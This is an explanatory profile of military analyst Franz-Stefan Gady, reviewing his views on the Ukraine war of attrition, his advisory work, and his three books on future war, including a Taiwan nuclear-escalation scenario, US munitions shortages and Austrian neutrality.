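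According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), Russian gains were close to zero by late May 2026. Ukraine had regained the overall advantage in drones and was beginning to use small mechanized attacks again. This is the closest the war has come to the sequence that Gady and Kofman described, with drones doing much of what they had expected artillery to do. In July, Re: Russia went further and called Putin's war of attrition a failure.

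Gady was less optimistic. On September 18, the Austrian newspaper *Heute* reported in *Experte schockiert jetzt mit düsterer Prognose alle* (2026) that he thought Russia had advantages and expected no ceasefire before spring. He thought negotiations would come only "after Kramatorsk", presumably meaning after the battle for that city in the Donbas.

He had discussed why such judgments are difficult in his June 17 interview for the Defense & Aerospace Daily Podcast, but the CNAS notice did not summarize his reasons. Part of the difficulty is that the usual measures can conflict. In January 2024, Kofman, Lee and Dara Massicot argued in War on the Rocks' *Hold, Build, and Strike* that territory matters less in the long run than the balance of attrition, the ability to rebuild forces, industrial mobilization and skill in using force at scale. Anyone can follow territorial changes on a map, but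 both governments keep their losses and reserves secret. Money can also change the outlook without moving the front. Gady told Doringer that the €90 billion loan the European Union approved in April 2026 could keep Ukraine fighting for some time.

Territory still matters for Ukraine's aims. Daily Friend's *Ukraine a theory of victory* (2026) reported in August that units near Zaporizhzhia described advances of less than 100 meters a week, and observed that land is very hard to regain without forces that can maneuver. Gady and Kofman's account of how attrition and maneuver connect has held up fairly well, but their theory has not yet produced a victory. It is also hard to disprove, because any failed attack can be explained as the result of too little attrition.

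### Advice to armed forces

Gady says he shares what he learns in the field with military and political leaders in Europe and the United States. CNAS says he advises armed forces on structural reform and the future of high-intensity warfare, but names no client or project.

Gady's only publicly named client is the Bundesheer, Austria's armed forces; no source names an American one. A 2026 press report, copied in *Medienberichte 2026* (2026) on the military forum Doppeladler, mentions in passing that he advises the Bundesheer. The report does not specify the task, dates or fee, or whether he does the work through his consulting firm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what he recommended or whether any army acted on it.

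An analyst who advises armed forces and also comments on them in public may get better information from the advisory work, but confidentiality can prevent him from publishing it, and he may hesitate to criticize a client. No source shows that this conflict has affected Gady's public comments. The Austrian press report mentioned his work for the Bundesheer in the same sentence as his new book, so its readers could take that work into account.

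## Three books on future war

The new book, *Überfall*, was Gady's third in twenty months. All three deal largely with wars that have not happened, so Gady bases his scenarios on military doctrine, weapon stocks, geography and earlier wars. He can use this material to argue that a war could take a certain course or that an army would run out of missiles, but not to estimate how likely the war is.

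### *Die Rückkehr des Krieges*

*Die Rückkehr des Krieges* (The Return of War) came out in October 2024, and the retailer jpc lists an updated paperback from March 30, 2026. The book distinguishes the nature of war, which stays the same, from its character, which changes with weapons and methods. Gady takes much of this from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer and theorist. In a March 2025 review, Marcel Berni, who teaches strategic studies at the Swiss military academy, describes a long middle part on war's political context, its violence, the role of chance and how opponents react to each other.

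Gady expects misjudgments to cause more wars. In his view, Europeans take stability for granted because they have forgotten how wars start, and new technology encourages governments to believe that they can win quickly, precisely and almost without bloodshed. He also thinks the United States is losing its power to deter attackers, that the consensus in Washington about America's role in the world has collapsed, and that even the American military could not sustain a war against China and Russia at the same time.

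His remedy is deterrence, meaning forces strong enough that an attacker expects heavy losses. He rejects the "passive, parasitic pacifism" he sees in German-speaking Europe because it relies on others to do the fighting. He answers the objection that weapons lead to arms races by arguing that escalation occurs only when defense policy becomes detached from diplomacy or dictates foreign policy, as in the German Empire before 1914. In his view, European forces are so weak that for some time they will only be catching up.

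The word "only" is too strong. A government judges its neighbor's missiles by what they can do, so a build-up can alarm it even if the neighbor repeatedly says the purpose is defensive. Gady partly concedes this when he asks for a balance between rearmament and dialogue. He also credits Europe's peace after 1945 to American arms and the nuclear balance. That is plausible, but nobody can test whether the peace would have held without them.

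The last part covers what armed forces should do, above all Germany's. Gady concludes from current stocks that Europe has only a limited ability to deter Russia. He wants the Bundeswehr to be able to fight for longer, which requires more people, money, reserves and exercises. His scenarios range from a modern "cabinet war", fought by governments for limited aims, to a NATO war against Russia and China together. He warns that he covers air, naval and nuclear warfare only briefly. This is a gap in a book about deterring a nuclear power, and it probably weakens the China scenario most.

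The jury of the German Non-Fiction Prize (Deutscher Sachbuchpreis) nominated the book in 2025, praising the "painful precision" with which Gady dissects Europe's political mistakes. The publisher, Lübbe, lists this nomination and a place on the longlist for the broadcaster NDR's non-fiction prize, but no win.

Berni's review is more useful than either because he also found faults. He thought the section on strategic culture, meaning a society's habits of thinking about force, made too little use of existing research. He also found it odd that Gady opened the section with a reference to the Duden, the standard German dictionary. He noted that Gady suddenly writes like a German policy adviser in the last part, and he called the book a very personal and partly anecdotal appeal. Still, he defended Gady against the charge of warmongering and recommended the book as a wake-up call. Berni works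 at a military academy and shares Gady's premise that Europe needs stronger forces, so he scrutinizes the scholarship more than that premise.

### *How the United States Would Fight China*

Gady had begun developing the argument of his second book in a 2021 *Survival* article on maneuver and attrition. The Marine Corps Association's *Updating Defeat Mechanisms* summarizes what is almost certainly that article. American doctrine, including multi-domain operations, aimed to paralyze an enemy through maneuver. Gady argued that new sensors made moving formations much easier to find and hit, so paralysis would be harder to achieve and armies would have to rely more on attrition. A year earlier, he and Stronell had advised NATO on how to make multi-domain operations work.

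The U.S. Naval Institute article in defense of maneuver argues that attrition is not enough. Its reading of current doctrine fairly answers a complaint about wording, but it does not settle whether the United States has enough weapons to destroy enemy forces, a question that takes up much of the later book.

In *How the United States Would Fight China* (2025), Gady draws on doctrine and force structure to argue that American plans for a war over Taiwan would probably fail. These plans depend on gaining information superiority early and winning quickly. He considers a long war of attrition more likely and thinks American industry, society and armed forces are not ready for one.

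He sets out the plan and its dangers in *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?* (2025), a Foreign Policy article he adapted from the book. In the article's scenario, China invades Taiwan. American forces fire more than 33,000 precision-guided munitions at over 8,500 locations in their opening strikes, while cyberattacks cripple China's military networks. Beijing has to retreat or face defeat, and few Americans die.

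Gady's point is that this success could itself lead to nuclear war:

1. The strikes destroy missile launchers, headquarters and communications, so China's leaders lose weapons and information at the same time.
2. The leaders know that the United States has far more nuclear warheads, about 3,700 against 600 in 2024. They may doubt that they could still retaliate after an American first strike.
3. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the same bases often hold both. Its crews practice firing the one and then loading the other. Beijing therefore cannot tell whether the Americans are hunting conventional missiles or preparing a nuclear attack.
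4. Afraid of losing its nuclear weapons unused, Beijing explodes one over open water as a warning.
5. Washington has to decide whether this really is a warning, and may attack the remaining Chinese weapons first.

The warhead numbers and the DF-26's dual role are the best-supported parts of this scenario. The panic in Beijing is conjecture, since no nuclear power has ever come under attack on such a scale.

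Gady also thinks the plan could fail because armies often fight on without their leaders. Russia lost many generals in the first year of its war in Ukraine, and Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State group remained effective until their enemies destroyed their forces. The three armed groups are poor comparisons for China, whose ships and missile brigades depend much more on central networks. The two arguments also conflict somewhat, because strikes that leave Chinese forces able to fight on should frighten Beijing less. Both could still be right if China's leaders lost contact with forces that kept fighting.

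#### Are there enough missiles?

In war games that Gady cites, the United States ran out of antiship missiles in three days and of long-range land-attack weapons in 10 to 14. The 2026 war with Iran used up a substantial part of actual US munitions stocks. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, published estimates for four important types. The remaining stocks below are calculated from its figures and exclude new deliveries.

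| Munition | Used against Iran | Share of prewar stock | Remainder, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 850 | 27% | 2,300 |
| JASSM-ER air-launched cruise missile | 1,100 | 42% | 1,500 |
| Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | 1,200 | 52% | 1,100 |
| THAAD interceptor | 200 | 52% | 185 |

Before the war, the United States had about 5,750 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs, roughly a sixth of the 33,000 munitions in Gady's scenario. The 3,800 or so left afterwards would cover fewer than 1,000 of his 8,500 locations at four missiles each.

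The scenario is still possible. Gady does not break the 33,000 down by type, and the United States has other missiles and many guided bombs. CNAS's *Can the United States Sustain Its War Against Iran?* (2026) called direct-attack weapons plentiful, and CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* described a shortage only of advanced interceptors and weapons fired from a distance. But to drop a bomb, an aircraft has to fly close to its target, through air defenses it could avoid by firing a long-range missile, so the quick victory with few American deaths depends on the scarce weapons.

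In *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, published by CNAS in October 2026, Carlton Haelig writes that the Iran war consumed over half of the stock of high-end interceptors and that the 2027 budget is "necessary but insufficient" for closing the gap. CNAS is Gady's own think tank, but an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026), also found a few stocks critically short, though some were in good shape.

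Replacing the Tomahawks will be slow. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts the number used at more than 1,000, somewhat above JINSA's figure. The United States ordered an average of 86 a year over the past decade. Recent production has been below 200 a year, and even at 200, replacing 1,000 would take five years. The manufacturer, Raytheon, wants the capacity to build more than 1,000 a year, and the Navy requested 785 for 2027, so the wait could shorten.

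#### "Smart" attrition

Gady proposes a "smart attritional approach". American forces would concentrate on defeating the invasion and avoid widespread strikes on command systems that China may also need for its nuclear weapons. They would buy more torpedoes, large numbers of shorter-range unmanned systems, and more air and missile defenses. Long-range strikes would support the battle, but American forces would not rely on them to win it.

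This would close off one route to nuclear war. It would also leave more of China's launchers and headquarters working, so American ships and bases would come under heavier attack. Chinese leaders watching their invasion fleet sink might still consider using nuclear weapons. The Iran war has also made Gady's approach harder to carry out, because it used interceptors that the approach requires.

Gady doubts that the United States will pay for any of this, since Americans have not agreed that Taiwan is worth a war. In most of the war games, Taiwan defeated the invasion with American and Japanese help, but the United States lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Gady calls for an honest conversation about such losses, but his own estimates of American deaths differ widely, from "tens of thousands" in one passage to "thousands" in another.

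The casualty figures are uncertain because the designers of a war game have to decide how many missiles hit, with no past war between the United States and China to draw on. The finding that missiles run out is more reliable because it depends mostly on stocks and the rate of fire. Neither result shows whether China will attack. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) accepts that a war over Taiwan could empty American stocks very quickly, but argues that Xi Jinping would weigh broader factors before starting one.

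#### Reception

Hurst's page for the book carries five warm endorsements, three of them from people with institutional ties to Gady. Stacie Pettyjohn directs the CNAS program he belongs to, and CNAS also lists Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, among its experts. Meia Nouwens works at IISS, Gady's former employer. The other two, strategy historian Lawrence Freedman and retired Australian general Mick Ryan, have no such obvious tie. Publishers print only praise, so none of the five endorsements counts as a review.

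The independent reviews contain little analysis. Table.Media's *How the United States Would Fight China* (2025) called the book sober. Paradigm Shift's *How the United States Would Fight China* (2026) placed it at the center of the debate about rivalry between the United States and China, and mostly summarized its argument. No review found so far checks Gady's reading of American doctrine.

### *Überfall*

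Gady turned to his own country in *Überfall* (2026), published in May with the subtitle "When War Comes to Us". He told the magazine profil in an interview that he wanted to make the military threat concrete because most Austrians seemed to feel that it did not concern them (Geets, 2026, *Kriegsszenario in Österreich*).

In the book, Russia attacks the Baltic states in early 2029. Its bombers then make the Brenner motorway, the Karawanks tunnel and the Danube bridges at Linz and Vienna impassable. Hundreds of Russian sleeper agents attack infrastructure and Austrian soldiers, and there is house-to-house fighting.

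Gady explained the reasoning to Doringer. A ceasefire in Ukraine gives Russia a few years to train better troops. Russia then seizes a small part of the Baltic states and threatens to use tactical nuclear weapons if NATO tries to take it back. NATO has only a small force there and must send reinforcements across Europe, some of them through Austria. Vienna could turn them away, but Gady thinks this would isolate a small country that depends on its neighbors for security. Russia would therefore probably strike Austria, Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovenia before the first large convoys set off. He says Russia can build millions of drones a year, has tripled or quadrupled its missile production, and can reach Austria with both.

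All of this shows that Russia could attack Austria, but it is less clear whether Austria would be worth the missiles. The direct land route from Germany to the Baltic states runs through Poland, while Austria matters more for traffic between Italy and Germany and for a war that spreads to southeastern Europe. In a fight over a strip of Estonia, Russia might prefer to use its missiles on Polish railways and German ports. The publisher states in its description that war would "definitely" reach Austrian soil. Gady was more careful with Doringer. He called attacks on Austria very likely if NATO and Russia went to war, and said that good deterrence and diplomacy could prevent that war.

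The date also looks early now, because the scenario depends heavily on a pause in the war that has not begun. In September 2026, Gady expected no ceasefire in Ukraine before spring, which would leave Russia less than two years to rebuild before the attack in the book. In July, he had told Peternel (2026) in *Militärexperte Gady*, an interview for the newspaper Kurier, that Russia was slowly running out of options. The scenario can still be useful if its date is wrong.

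#### Neutrality

Austria declared its neutrality in 1955 to get the Soviet army to leave. Gady thinks neutrality will now do more harm than good. Senn and Troy (2025), in *Österreichs Neutralität*, a volume of scholarly debate, describe how Austria lay between two blocs during the Cold War and now lies inside the territory of the EU and NATO. It is so further from any front and closer to NATO's supply lines. An attack on Estonia would also involve Austria politically from the first day, because the EU treaty obliges members to help one another against armed attack, with an exception for the special defense policies of some states.

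A defender of neutrality could reply that Russia would have little reason to bomb Austrian bridges if Austria kept the convoys out. Gady's answer about isolation concerns a different risk. The disagreement is over whether Austria has more to fear from Russian missiles or from neighbors it has let down, and a war scenario cannot settle that. It also depends on whether Moscow would believe an Austrian promise to keep the roads closed.

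Doringer raised the objection that more weapons lead to more violence. Gady replied that Russia moved against Crimea in 2014, when European forces were at their weakest since 1989 and the Americans were busy elsewhere. He added that Eastern European countries cut their military budgets as soon as they had joined NATO. The Crimea example shows that Russia did not need European rearmament as a reason to attack, but rearmament could still provoke violence in other cases. European military budgets had already been rising again for several years before the full-scale invasion of 2022.

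#### Reception in Austria and Germany

In *Neutralität*, an article for the German Catholic newspaper Die Tagespost, Baier (2026) calls the book a bestseller and agrees with Gady that neutrality has turned from a diplomatic tool into a myth that Austrians do not dare to question. A reviewer for Das Literatur Blog gave the book five stars in November 2026. She recalled the Spannocchi doctrine, Austria's plan in the 1970s and 1980s to slow a Warsaw Pact advance so much that marching through the country would not be worth it. She argued that drones and missiles have ended that kind of protection, and went further than Gady by suggesting that war in Austria is a matter of time.

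No named Austrian critic of the book has turned up, which is surprising for an attack on a national symbol. When Gady repeated his warning in an October debate on the Austrian broadcaster ORF, Colonel Markus Reisner, a military analyst, put more weight on the information war, according to Heute's *Gefährdungsstufe 4 von 5* (2026). This is a difference of emphasis, since Gady's scenario also has disinformation and panic overwhelming Austrian society before the Alpine routes are cut.

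### Artificial intelligence and the human factor

Gady's books treat artificial intelligence (AI) as part of an older hope that better information will make wars short. Information superiority means knowing more than the enemy, knowing it sooner and acting on it first. In the war over Taiwan that he describes, both sides compete for this advantage in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. Algorithms could help sort the data and pick targets. Gady objects that a side can win this contest and still face an enemy who keeps fighting or resorts to nuclear weapons.

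Gady's plan for Taiwan calls for large numbers of unmanned weapons, but he faults American military culture for preferring advanced technology to mass. According to Berni, Gady also rejects technological determinism, the belief that technology decides wars by itself, and wants armies to buy a broad mix of complementary weapons.

Gady thinks people remain central to war partly because training matters so much, as he argued about Russia's army. In *The Return of War*, he adds that the function of any weapon is to kill or threaten people to achieve political goals. Better software may find those people faster, but a government still has to decide when to stop fighting.

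No detailed statement by Gady about AI from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The Foreign Policy article does not mention AI, but he writes in it that technological superiority alone cannot guarantee quick success against an equal opponent.

Reisner expects more of AI. In *Mit KI erleben wir einen Evolutionsschritt im Krieg* (Niemeyer, 2026), an interview for the German news site ntv, he called it an evolutionary step in war. He credited it with helping Ukraine hold the Russians at the front and hit oil export facilities far behind it, and he saw a new phase of the war beginning. The effect of AI is hard to separate from that of more drones, better intelligence and experienced crews. Reisner and Gady could both be right, because more accurate strikes can speed up attrition without replacing it. A quick victory by the side with the better software would be evidence against Gady's view, but Ukraine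 was in the fifth year of its war when Reisner spoke.
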